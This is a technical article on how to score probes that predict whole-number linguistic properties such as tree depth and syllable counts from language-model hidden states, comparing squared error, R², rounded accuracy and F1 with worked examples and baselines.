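# Scoring probes for integer-valued linguistic properties: mean squared error, weighted F1 after rounding, and what a probe result shows

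## Probes, whole-number properties and the two ways to score them

Probing is a way to study what information a neural network carries about its input. Researchers run text through a trained language model and record the intermediate numbers it computes. They then train a much smaller model, the probe, to predict a known property of the text from those numbers. If the probe predicts well on text it was not trained on, they usually conclude that the language model "encodes" the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach back to 2015 studies of word vectors. Probing is now routine, and *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, covers 147 studies that use it.

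Many of the properties are whole numbers, such as the number of words in a sentence or the depth of its syntax tree. A probe for such a property may output a fraction, such as 3.4. A researcher can measure how far 3.4 is from the true value, or round it to 3 and check whether 3 is right. These two scoring methods sometimes rank the same probes differently, so a researcher who reports only one can reach a conclusion that the other would not support.

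### Hidden states and frozen models

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which combines information from different tokens and outputs a new vector for every position. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) probed Glot500-m, a multilingual model with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each.

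Probing for a property of a whole sentence requires one vector per sentence, and studies differ in how they get it. Kokot and Poelman averaged the hidden states of all the tokens. In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) used only the hidden state of a special marker that Google's BERT places before the first word.

Belinkov writes f for the language model, f_l(x) for its hidden states at layer l on a text x, and g for the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a predicted value of the property. The language model stays frozen, so training changes only the weights of g. Otherwise, training could add the property to the language model's hidden states, and a good score would reveal little about what they encoded before.

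The simplest probe for a number predicts it as a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state h, plus a constant: ŷ = w·h + b. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, used this kind of probe for syllable counts. They took 2,000 common English words, looked up their syllable counts in a pronouncing dictionary, and ran each word through several language models. They fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to 80% of the words and scored it on the other 20%. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

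The held-out 20% is essential. The larger Llama models in the study have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and there are only 1,600 training words. With more weights than training words, a linear probe without the penalty could fit those words exactly, whatever their labels.

### One sentence and its numbers

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence, except the root, to another word called its head. In "The dog that chased the cat slept", the root is the main verb, "slept". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, define the depth of a word as the number of links between it and the root.

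| Position | Word | Head | Links to the root | Distance to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | dog | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | dog | slept | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | that | chased | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | chased | dog | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | the | cat | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | cat | chased | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | slept | (root) | 0 | – |

The word count is 7. The tree depth is 4, which is the depth of the deepest word, the second "the". The longest distance between a word and its head is 5, because the relative clause separates "dog" from "slept".

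These values depend on conventions. Kokot and Poelman count punctuation marks as tokens, so a full stop would raise the length to 8. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) counts words separately from the language model's tokens, which can be more numerous because models split rare words. Definitions of tree depth vary more. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, measured it on a constituency tree, which nests phrases inside larger phrases. Under their definition, the example sentence has a depth of 8. Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-PROBE*, switched to the dependency tree when they built a version of the same task in five languages. Two papers can therefore both report accuracy on "tree depth" but define it differently.

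Syllable counts ("musical" has three) and bracket depth are simpler. Bracket depth is the number of brackets still open at a given point in a string, so for ([{}]) the depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Researchers train small models on such strings because a few lines of code can compute the true depth at every position, whereas syntax trees usually come from an automatic parser that makes mistakes.

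Language proficiency is a less clear example of a whole-number property. The Common European Framework grades learners from A1 to C2. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed for these levels in 6,049 learner essays, after merging the top two levels. The levels are ordered but have no fixed unit, so the step from A1 to A2 may differ in size from the step from B1 to B2.

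### Classes or a regression

One approach turns the numbers into classes. Its best-known tasks come from Conneau and colleagues and are run through a toolkit called SentEval. The sentences are taken from a corpus of books and have 5 to 28 words, with 100,000 for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. In the length task, the probe picks one of six ranges. Sahak, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects*, list these as 5–8, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20, 21–25 and 26–28 words, which are not quite equal in width, although Conneau and colleagues describe them as equal. Confusing 20 words with 21 counts as an error under this scoring, but confusing 21 with 25 does not.

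In the depth task, the values run from 5 to 12, and each is a separate class. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled the sentences to remove that correlation. This seems to have worked, at least against a simple predictor. A linear classifier given only sentence length gets 18.1% of depths right, and always choosing the most common class gets 17.9%. (Eight equally common classes would give 12.5%, so the test set is less balanced than the paper describes.) An encoder trained on English–German translation reached 52.3%. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand and found the parser's annotation correct in 84% of them, which the team took as a reasonable ceiling for the task.

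A classifier probe computes a score for each class from the hidden state and turns the scores into probabilities. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) does this for bracket depth, with a linear probe and the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probability on the correct class. The loss ignores the order of the classes, so if the true depth is 5, probability wrongly placed on 6 raises the loss as much as the same probability placed on 12. The probe's accuracy of 52.3% also ignores order, so it doesn't show whether the misses were off by one level or by six.

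The other tradition fits a regression to predict the number itself. Miaschi and colleagues did this for 68 features of English sentences, including sentence length, parse depth and the length of dependency links, with a linear probe on each of BERT's 12 layers. Regression takes the order of the values into account, but a linear regression assumes that the property grows in even steps along a single direction in the space of hidden states, while a classifier can assign each value its own region. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained both kinds of probe on the same hidden states and added an ordinal regression, which also uses one direction but learns where along it each level begins, so the steps can be uneven.

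Researchers who use regression do not agree on a score either. Miaschi and colleagues report Spearman's rank correlation, which measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. Kokot and Poelman report squared error, and Liao and Shi report R². Sahak and colleagues say accuracy is the most popular measure across probing as a whole.

### The scores on one set of predictions

Suppose a regression probe predicts the tree depth of eight held-out sentences. The figures are invented for illustration.

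| Sentence | True depth | Prediction | Error | Squared error | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.3 | +0.3 | 0.09 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2.6 | +0.6 | 0.36 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3.2 | +0.2 | 0.04 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 3.4 | +0.4 | 0.16 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 3 |
| G | 4 | 3.7 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 4 |
| H | 4 | 3.3 | −0.7 | 0.49 | 3 |

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, which here is 1.28 / 8 = 0.16. Its unit is squared links of the tree, which is hard to picture, so people often take the square root to get the root mean squared error (RMSE), here 0.4 links.

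Whether 0.16 is good depends on how much the true depths vary. Their mean is 3 and four of the eight lie one link away from it, so their variance is 4 / 8 = 0.5. R² is one minus the MSE divided by this variance, which here is 1 − 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.68. A baseline that always predicts the mean gets an R² of 0, and anything worse gets a negative R².

R² also does not depend on the scale of the labels. Relabelling the depths so that 2 became 0 and 4 became 1 would reduce the MSE from 0.16 to 0.04, though the predictions would be no better, and R² would stay at 0.68. Kokot and Poelman report an MSE of 0.002 for tree depth, but they used normalised labels, so this does not mean that the probe missed by a few hundredths of a link. The R² values of Liao and Shi are easier to interpret. Their best probe for syllable counts reached 0.713 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.629 on the far smaller GPT-2 and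 0.582 on Mistral 7B. Probes on random vectors instead of hidden states never scored above 0.001.

Rounding each prediction to the nearest whole number turns the same probe into a classifier. Six of the eight rounded values are correct, an accuracy of 0.75. Precision and recall measure performance at each depth separately. Precision is the share of the sentences assigned to a depth that actually have it. Recall is the share of the sentences with that depth that the probe assigned to it. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

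| Depth | Sentences with this depth | Assigned | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Two ways of averaging these three scores are common. Macro F1 is their plain mean, 0.71, so rare and frequent depths count equally. Weighted F1 multiplies each score by the share of sentences that have that depth: 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.73. All of these figures can be compared with those of the constant baseline, which here outputs 3 every time.

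| Score | Probe | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| RMSE | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| R² | 0.68 | 0 |
| Accuracy after rounding | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 after rounding | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Weighted F1 after rounding | 0.73 | 0.33 |

The prediction for sentence E is off by 0.4 and counts as fully correct after rounding, while the prediction for B is off by 0.6 and counts as fully wrong. Rounding discards everything else about the errors, so the two kinds of score can disagree.

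The choice of score is separate from the choice of probe. One can round a regression probe's output and compute F1, as here, or treat a classifier's predicted class as a number and compute its squared error.

### What "the model encodes tree depth" can mean

Belinkov points out that studies describe a successful probe in terms such as quality, readability or usability, often without defining them. Three meanings of the phrase "the model encodes X" are relevant here.

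The weakest claim is that X is decodable, meaning that some probe can recover it from the hidden states. For many properties, this shows little. For example, the text determines the word count, so if the hidden states preserve the text, a powerful enough probe could count the words itself. A high score may then reflect what the probe learned during its own training. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

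A stricter claim is that X is decodable by a linear map. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) tests this by comparing a linear probe and a small neural network trained on the same hidden states. Hewitt and Manning tested a particularly demanding version by looking for a single matrix B such that, for every word in every sentence, the squared length of the vector Bh matches the depth of the word in the tree. On one layer of BERT-large, the resulting order of the words had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true order. They concede that a neural network probe would almost certainly recover trees more accurately, but it would not have tested their claim about the geometry of the hidden states. Rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted depths are correct, since a probe that outputs 2, 4 and 6 for depths of 1, 2 and 3 also gets a perfect score.

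The last claim is that the model uses X, meaning that its output depends on X. No probe score, however high, can establish this, because the language model plays no further part once it has produced the hidden states. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, decoded bracket depth with high accuracy but explicitly declined to claim that depth affected the model's predictions. Their caution looks justified, given the results of Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They also found depth decodable in small models trained on brackets, but when they removed the directions that carried it, the models matched brackets about as well as before.

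A weighted F1 of 0.73 is compatible with all of these claims but does not prove any of them on its own. It needs a comparison, and the right one depends on the claim. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only sentence length addresses a different objection from comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. We therefore need to determine which score and which comparison support each claim.

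## What arithmetic shows about squared error and rounded scores

A prediction rounds to the right whole number when its error is smaller than half a unit. Accuracy after rounding is therefore the share of errors between −0.5 and 0.5, while the MSE averages the squares of all the errors. Neither can be calculated from the other without knowing how the errors are distributed.

### If the errors follow a normal distribution

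Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The MSE is then s². Dividing the limits of −0.5 and 0.5 by s puts them in standard units, so

accuracy = Φ(1/(2s)) − Φ(−1/(2s)) = 2Φ(1/(2s)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| MSE | s | Accuracy with normal errors | Lowest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
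| 0.04 | 0.2 | 99% | 84% |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 90% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 68% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 38% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% | 0% |

The last column gives a lower bound on accuracy that holds whether or not the errors are normal. A rounded prediction is wrong only if its error is at least 0.5, which means a squared error of at least 0.25. The share of wrong answers therefore cannot exceed MSE / 0.25, so accuracy is at least 1 − 4 × MSE. This bound is uninformative when the MSE is 0.25 or more.

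In the example with eight sentences, the MSE was 0.16. The formula gives an accuracy of 79%, and the actual figure was 75%.

In the table, accuracy rises only from 99% to 100% as MSE falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so two layers that differ fourfold in squared error look nearly the same after rounding. When errors are large, accuracy is roughly 0.4/s, so halving the typical error roughly doubles accuracy.

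R² also depends on how much the labels vary. Suppose a probe has an R² of 0.9. If the labels are tree depths with a variance of 0.5, the MSE is 0.05 and the formula gives an accuracy of 97%. If they are sentence lengths with a standard deviation of 5 words, the variance is 25, the MSE is 2.5 and the accuracy is 25%. For this reason, *Metrics and scoring*, in scikit-learn's user guide, warns that R² may not be comparable across datasets. On a single test set, R² and MSE always rank probes the same way.

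### Two probes that reverse the ranking

A probe that is exactly right on 90% of items and off by 5 on the rest has an MSE of 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. Its accuracy is 90%, not the 25% that normal errors would give. A probe that is off by 0.6 on every item has a much lower MSE, 0.36, for which the formula gives 60% accuracy, but its actual accuracy is 0 because every prediction rounds to the wrong integer.

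Occasional large errors can come from the labels. When an automatic parser gets a sentence badly wrong, a probe that predicts the correct depth still incurs a large squared error. A constant offset can appear when a researcher fits a probe on one kind of text and tests it on another. If every error is +0.6, subtracting 0.6 from every prediction makes the probe perfect, so an accuracy of 0 is little evidence of what the hidden states contain. If the errors are a mixture of +0.6 and −0.6, no constant shift corrects them all.

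A histogram of the errors would settle which case applies. It takes one line of code.

### The mean and the most probable value

The two scores also reward different predictions when the probe is uncertain. Suppose the hidden state leaves several values of the property Y possible. For any prediction c, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)².

The probe cannot change Var(Y), and the other term is zero when c equals the mean of the possible values. Squared loss therefore pushes a probe towards the conditional mean, the average value of the property given the hidden state. The expected accuracy of a prediction is the probability of the value it rounds to, so accuracy is highest when the prediction rounds to the most probable value, the mode.

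If the true value is equally likely to be 2 or 4, predicting 3 gives an MSE of 1 and an accuracy of 0. Predicting 2 doubles the MSE to 2 and raises the accuracy to 50%.

This example is extreme, but a skewed distribution is enough to cause the same conflict, and many linguistic counts have a long tail of high values. Suppose that, given a hidden state, the probabilities for tree depth are 45% for 3, 25% for 4, 20% for 5 and 10% for 6. The mean is 3.95.

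| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 3.95 | 1.05 | 25% |
| Mode, 3 | 1.95 | 45% |

A regression probe that has learned these probabilities perfectly outputs 3.95, which rounds to 4 and is right only a quarter of the time. A classifier that has learned the same probabilities predicts 3, the most likely value. If a paper compares the accuracy of a classifier with that of a rounded regression, part of the gap may arise because the regression predicts the mean and the classifier predicts the most likely value. A researcher can avoid this problem by using a classifier's probabilities for both scores, taking the mean of the distribution to measure squared error and its mode to measure accuracy.

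Forecasters have the same difficulty. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true conditional mean. Another always predicted 5, and a third always predicted 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 22.73 for the constant 5 and 7.61 for the constant 0.05. However, the constant 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97, and the constant 5 had the lowest error relative to the forecast. The informed forecaster lost on these two measures only because it gave the mean. When Gneiting had a forecaster with the same knowledge give the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

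Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a score that suits it. For a probe, the training loss serves as the announced score. scikit-learn pairs squared error with the mean, absolute error with the median, and zero-one loss (one minus accuracy) with the mode. By Gneiting's standard, computing F1 from the rounded predictions of a least-squares probe evaluates the probe with a score it was not trained to optimize. This mismatch may be acceptable for comparing layers, since all of them are subject to it, but it may affect some layers more than others.

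### Why least-squares probes avoid extreme values

Least squares also compresses the range of the predictions. A least-squares fit with a constant term leaves training errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions, since otherwise rescaling the predictions would reduce the error further. It follows that the covariance between the predictions ŷ and the true values y equals the variance of the predictions, and that R² = Var(ŷ) / Var(y). The slope of a line fitted to the predictions as a function of the true values is then

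Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R².

With an R² of 0.5, a sentence that is 4 links deeper than average gets a prediction about 2 links above average. The slope of predictions against true depths equals R² exactly on the training data and approximately on new data. A ridge penalty usually shrinks the predictions somewhat further.

Researchers who predict people's ages from brain scans know this effect well. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* reports a slope of 0.77 and an R² of 0.76 for participants aged 7 to 20. *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* derives the effect for a regression with one input. In standard units, the prediction is the input multiplied by the correlation, so it is closer to the mean than the input is unless the correlation is perfect.

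Suppose tree depth has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a probe has an R² of 0.5. If depths and predictions are jointly normal, the predictions for sentences of a given depth have a standard deviation of 0.75. For sentences of depth 5, the predictions are centred on 5, and about 50% of them round correctly. For sentences of depth 9, the predictions are centred on 7, so only the roughly 2% that are at least two standard deviations above the centre round correctly.

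*Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) argues that this pattern is not a bias. A galaxy's true value consists of a part that the inputs reveal and a part that they don't, and when the value is unusually high, both parts tend to be high. The model can predict only the part that the inputs reveal. Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, call the same pattern a systematic bias. The disagreement is mostly about whether to hold the prediction or the true value fixed. When a well-fitted probe predicts 7, the average true depth is about 7, but for sentences with a true depth of 9, the average prediction is well below 9. F1 for depth 9 depends heavily on this second group because recall is measured within it.

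Lee and Chen also prove that the shrinkage reduces squared error. They start with predictions that are correct on average at every true value and move each one a fraction c of the way towards the mean. This lowers the MSE as long as c is less than (2 − 2R²) / (2 − R²). With an R² of 0.5, the limit is 0.67 and the MSE is lowest at c = 1/3. That choice reduces the MSE from 0.50 to 0.33 of the label variance, which raises R² to 0.67. The slope is also 0.67, as it must be by the derivation above.

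They used simulations to measure how much undoing it increases error. In each of 100 runs, they trained several regression methods on 100 observations and tested them on 100 others. When the true relationship was linear, the slope for the lasso (a linear regression whose penalty sets some weights to zero) fell short of 1 by 0.56 on the test data. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the shortfall was 0.75. A version of the lasso with constraints against shrinkage cut the shortfall to 0.08 but raised the RMSE from 0.56 to 0.68. A researcher who wants a probe to predict rare depths may therefore have to accept a higher MSE.

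More training data may not help. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) shows that in linear regression, noise in the inputs compresses the predictions however large the training set is. Ting studied measurements of starlight, but the argument plausibly extends to probes, since a hidden state also carries much information unrelated to the property.

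A correction applied to a probe's predictions can raise its scores by using the true values. In the study of participants aged 7 to 20, a correction raised R² from 0.76 to 0.81 and the correlation between predicted and true age from 0.87 to 0.92. Rescaling all the predictions with one linear function cannot raise that correlation, so the correction must have used other information, most likely the true ages.

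### A confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts how often each true value receives each prediction. The one below is an invented example with 200 sentences. The probe's predictions are compressed, so after rounding it never outputs 2 or 6.

| True depth | Predicted 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 80 |
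| 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 38 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 0 | 55 | 90 | 55 | 0 | 200 |

Call this the narrow probe. The wide probe below uses the full range and makes more mistakes in the middle.

| True depth | Predicted 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 33 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 52 | 14 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 33 | 5 | 50 |
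| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 50 | 76 | 50 | 12 | 200 |

The F1 of a depth is twice the number of its correct predictions divided by the sum of its row and column totals. For depth 3 and the narrow probe, this is 2 × 38 / (50 + 55) = 0.72.

| Depth | Share of sentences | F1, narrow probe | F1, wide probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
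| 5 | 25% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 5% | 0 | 0.64 |
| Weighted F1 | | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.44 | 0.65 |

Both probes have the same weighted F1 to two decimals, although the narrow probe fails completely on the shallowest and deepest sentences. Those two depths together have only 10% of the weight, so perfect performance on them could add at most 0.10. In macro F1 they have 40% of the weight, so the difference is obvious.

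If a depth has only ten sentences, two or three lucky predictions can noticeably change macro F1. According to the scikit-learn documentation, macro averaging also overemphasises rare classes if they matter less than common ones, but rare depths do matter for a claim that a model encodes depth across its whole range. Publishing the confusion matrix lets readers judge for themselves.

### What a constant prediction scores

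A probe that ignores the hidden state can get a respectable score. For squared error, the best constant prediction is the mean of the labels, which gives an MSE equal to the label variance. If the mean comes from the training set, the test MSE also includes the squared difference between the training and test means, so R² is usually slightly below 0. This baseline is the extreme case of shrinkage, with a slope of 0.

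After rounding, the best constant prediction is the most common class. If that class has share p, always predicting it gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so the class has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). All other classes have an F1 of 0. Weighted F1 is the one non-zero score multiplied by p, or 2p² / (1 + p). Macro F1 is 2p / (1 + p) divided by the number of classes.

| Share of the most common class | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 with five classes |
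|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

If 90% of the items belong to one class, always predicting that class gets a weighted F1 of 0.85, so a probe that scores 0.88 has closed less than a fifth of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. On SentEval's depth task, where the most common class makes up 17.9% of the items, this baseline gets only 0.05. The same weighted F1 can therefore mean very different things in two papers, but a reader who knows p, the share of the most common class, can work out the baseline even if the paper omits it.

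The rounded mean is not always the right baseline for F1, so each score needs its own constant. In the example where only 2 and 4 occur, the mean is 3, and always predicting 3 scores 0, while always predicting 2 gets an accuracy of 50%.

### Details of the code that move the score

NumPy, the numerical library behind much Python code, rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, so 1.5 and 2.5 both become 2, whereas many people learn at school to round 2.5 up to 3. Data APIs' *round*, part of a shared standard for such libraries, specifies the same rule as NumPy. Exact halves are rare if the probe's output has many decimal places, but common in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 represents only multiples of 0.125, so one in eight of the available values is an exact half. Rounding a probe's bfloat16 predictions of word counts would therefore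 favour even counts slightly.

A worse mistake is to convert the predictions to integers by dropping the fraction instead of rounding, which turns 3.9 into 3. With normal errors and an MSE of 0.09, this would cut accuracy from 90% to 50%.

A linear probe can predict an impossible value, such as a depth of −0.7. Clipping replaces any prediction outside the valid range with the nearest valid value. If all the true values lie in that range, clipping cannot increase the squared error or reduce the accuracy, and it sometimes corrects an answer. For example, −0.7 rounds to −1, but clipping changes it to 0, which may be right. The limits should come from the definition of the property or from the training labels, because taking them from the test labels gives the probe information about the answers.

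**Classes missing from the test set.** By default, scikit-learn's *f1_score* averages over every class that occurs in either the true labels or the predictions. Suppose the wide probe predicts 7 instead of 5 for one of the 200 test sentences, whose true depth is 6. Both predictions are wrong, but no test sentence has a depth of 7, so the new prediction adds a sixth class with an F1 of 0, and macro F1 falls from 0.65 to 0.54. Weighted F1 gives the new class no weight and rises slightly, from 0.660 to 0.662, because depth 5 has one fewer false prediction.

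Passing a fixed list of labels to the function prevents this, but any listed class that appears in neither the true labels nor the predictions then counts as 0 by default. Two researchers with identical predictions can therefore report different macro F1 scores. A paper should list the classes included in the average.

If a researcher scales depths to lie between 0 and 1 before training, they have to convert the predictions back to the original scale before rounding, because otherwise nearly all of them become 0 or 1. Kokot and Poelman's MSE of 0.002 for normalised tree depth would correspond to 0.2 squared links if depths had been divided by 10 links, and to 0.8 if they had been divided by 20. If the errors were normally distributed, accuracy after rounding would be 74% in the first case and 42% in the second.

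Fitting a probe to the logarithm of a number makes its errors relative to the number's size. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) fits probes to the base-2 logarithm of numbers with up to ten digits, so its MSE is computed from errors measured in doublings. It also counts the predictions within 1% of the true number. With small counts, the log transform makes larger values less likely to round correctly. If the errors in log₂ units have a standard deviation of 0.1, a true value of 2 rounds correctly 99.9% of the time and a true value of 20 only 28% of the time. The transform also changes which prediction minimizes MSE. If 2 and 8 are equally likely, the best prediction is 5 without the transform and 4 with it, because the base-2 logarithms of 2 and 8 average 2.

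### Other scores for ordered values

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. In the example with eight sentences, it is 0.35 links. MAE is easier to interpret than MSE and less sensitive to rare large errors. The probe that was exact on 90% of items and off by 5 on the others has an MAE of 0.5, which is better than the 0.6 of the probe that was always off by 0.6. Predicting the median minimizes MAE.

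Some researchers divide each error by the true value. *SylNet* (Seshadri and Räsänen, 2019) scores syllable counts from recorded speech this way, which makes an error of 1 on a phrase of 2 syllables count ten times as much as the same error on a phrase of 20. This suits recordings of very different lengths, but it favors low guesses. If the true value is equally likely to be 2 or 8, always predicting 2 gives an average relative error of 38%, while always predicting the mean of 5 gives 94%.

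Within-one accuracy is the share of rounded predictions that are at most one unit from the true value. It counts a miss by one as correct and treats all larger misses alike. With normal errors and an MSE of 1, it is 87%, compared with 38% for exact accuracy. It drops to 68% if a researcher counts unrounded predictions with an error of up to 1, so a paper should specify which version it uses. The baseline matters even more for within-one accuracy than for exact accuracy. In the data behind the two confusion matrices, a baseline that always answers 4 is within one link of the true value for 90% of sentences.

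Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the true values and the ranks of the predictions, so it depends only on order. Shrinking every prediction towards the mean by the same fraction therefore leaves it unchanged. Rounding the predictions first creates ties and discards part of their order.

Quadratic weighted kappa compares the squared disagreement between predicted and true classes with the disagreement one would expect if the two were unrelated but kept the same frequencies. For numerical classes, this works out as

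κ = 1 − MSE / (Var(y) + Var(ŷ) + (mean of y − mean of ŷ)²),

where ŷ is the rounded prediction. Perfect agreement gives 1, and any constant prediction gives 0. The formula resembles R², but the denominator includes the variance of the predictions. Compressed predictions make the denominator smaller, so for the same MSE they get a lower kappa.

Missing classes are a problem here too. By default, scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score* uses only the classes that occur in the data. It computes distances from the classes' positions in the list, not their values, according to the source code mirrored on the code-hosting site GitVerse. If only 2, 3 and 10 occur, predicting 3 for a true value of 10 counts as an error of 1, not 7. Passing the full range of values as the list of labels restores the correct distances.

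All of these scores can be computed from the two confusion matrices.

| Score on the rounded predictions | Narrow probe | Wide probe |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| MAE | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Within-one accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The narrow probe has an R² of 0.63 and a slope of 0.62, as expected from least squares. The wide probe has almost the same R², 0.62, but a slope of 0.86. The two probes would look equivalent in a paper that reported only MSE and weighted F1, even though one of them never identifies a sentence of depth 2 or 6.

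## Evidence from scoring the same number probes in several ways

Recovering 375 from the hidden state of "375" shows nothing about syntax, but number probes are useful here because researchers have scored them both by correlation and by exact match, on the same or similar hidden states. The labels also contain no parser errors. Many of the models add three-digit numbers almost perfectly, which they could hardly do without exact values, so there is evidence independent of the probes. However, numerals differ from counts such as tree depth because they span a much wider range and have decimal digits.

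### A high R² with few close predictions

Zhu and colleagues wrote 9,000 questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", where both numbers had the same length, with 1,000 questions for each length from 2 to 10 digits. They ran the questions through Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral 7B, took the hidden state at the last digit of each number, and fitted a ridge regression to the base-2 logarithm of the number. R² and the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values were high at every layer, but at every layer fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number.

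An error of e on the log scale multiplies the prediction by 2^e, so an error of 0.1 turns 5,678 into about 6,086. To be within 1%, a prediction needs a log-scale error below about 0.014. Since 1% is 57 for 5,678 and 50 million for five billion, this criterion is far more lenient than rounding for long numbers, but it is stricter for numbers below 50. For example, a prediction of 20.4 for a true value of 20 rounds correctly but is off by 2%.

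R² barely changes with errors of this size because the labels vary so much. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly over their range, their base-2 logarithms have a variance of about 74. With normally distributed errors, this variance gives the following figures.

| R² | RMSE in doublings | Typical factor | Share within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.82 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.27 | 1.21 | 4% |
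| 0.9999 | 0.09 | 1.06 | 13% |
| 0.99999 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |

A predictor given only the number of digits in each number would get an R² of 0.99 on these data. Llama 2 and Mistral split numbers into single digits, so a number's length is easy to recover from its token count. Length is probably much of what the probes detected at the first layer of Llama 2 7B, where they gave numbers of the same length nearly the same prediction. The predictions followed the true values closely by layer 10 but became noisier again in late layers.

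To control for length, Zhu and colleagues drew a random number with as many digits as a and b for each question and trained probes to predict it from the same hidden states. The squared error was consistently higher for the random numbers than for the real ones, so the hidden states contain information about the numbers beyond their length, which the high R² alone would not have shown.

The scores also diverged in a test on 8-digit numbers, where the probe had to predict the value of the digits read so far. The share of predictions within 1% of the correct value fell considerably as the sequence grew, while R², correlation and MSE stayed about the same.

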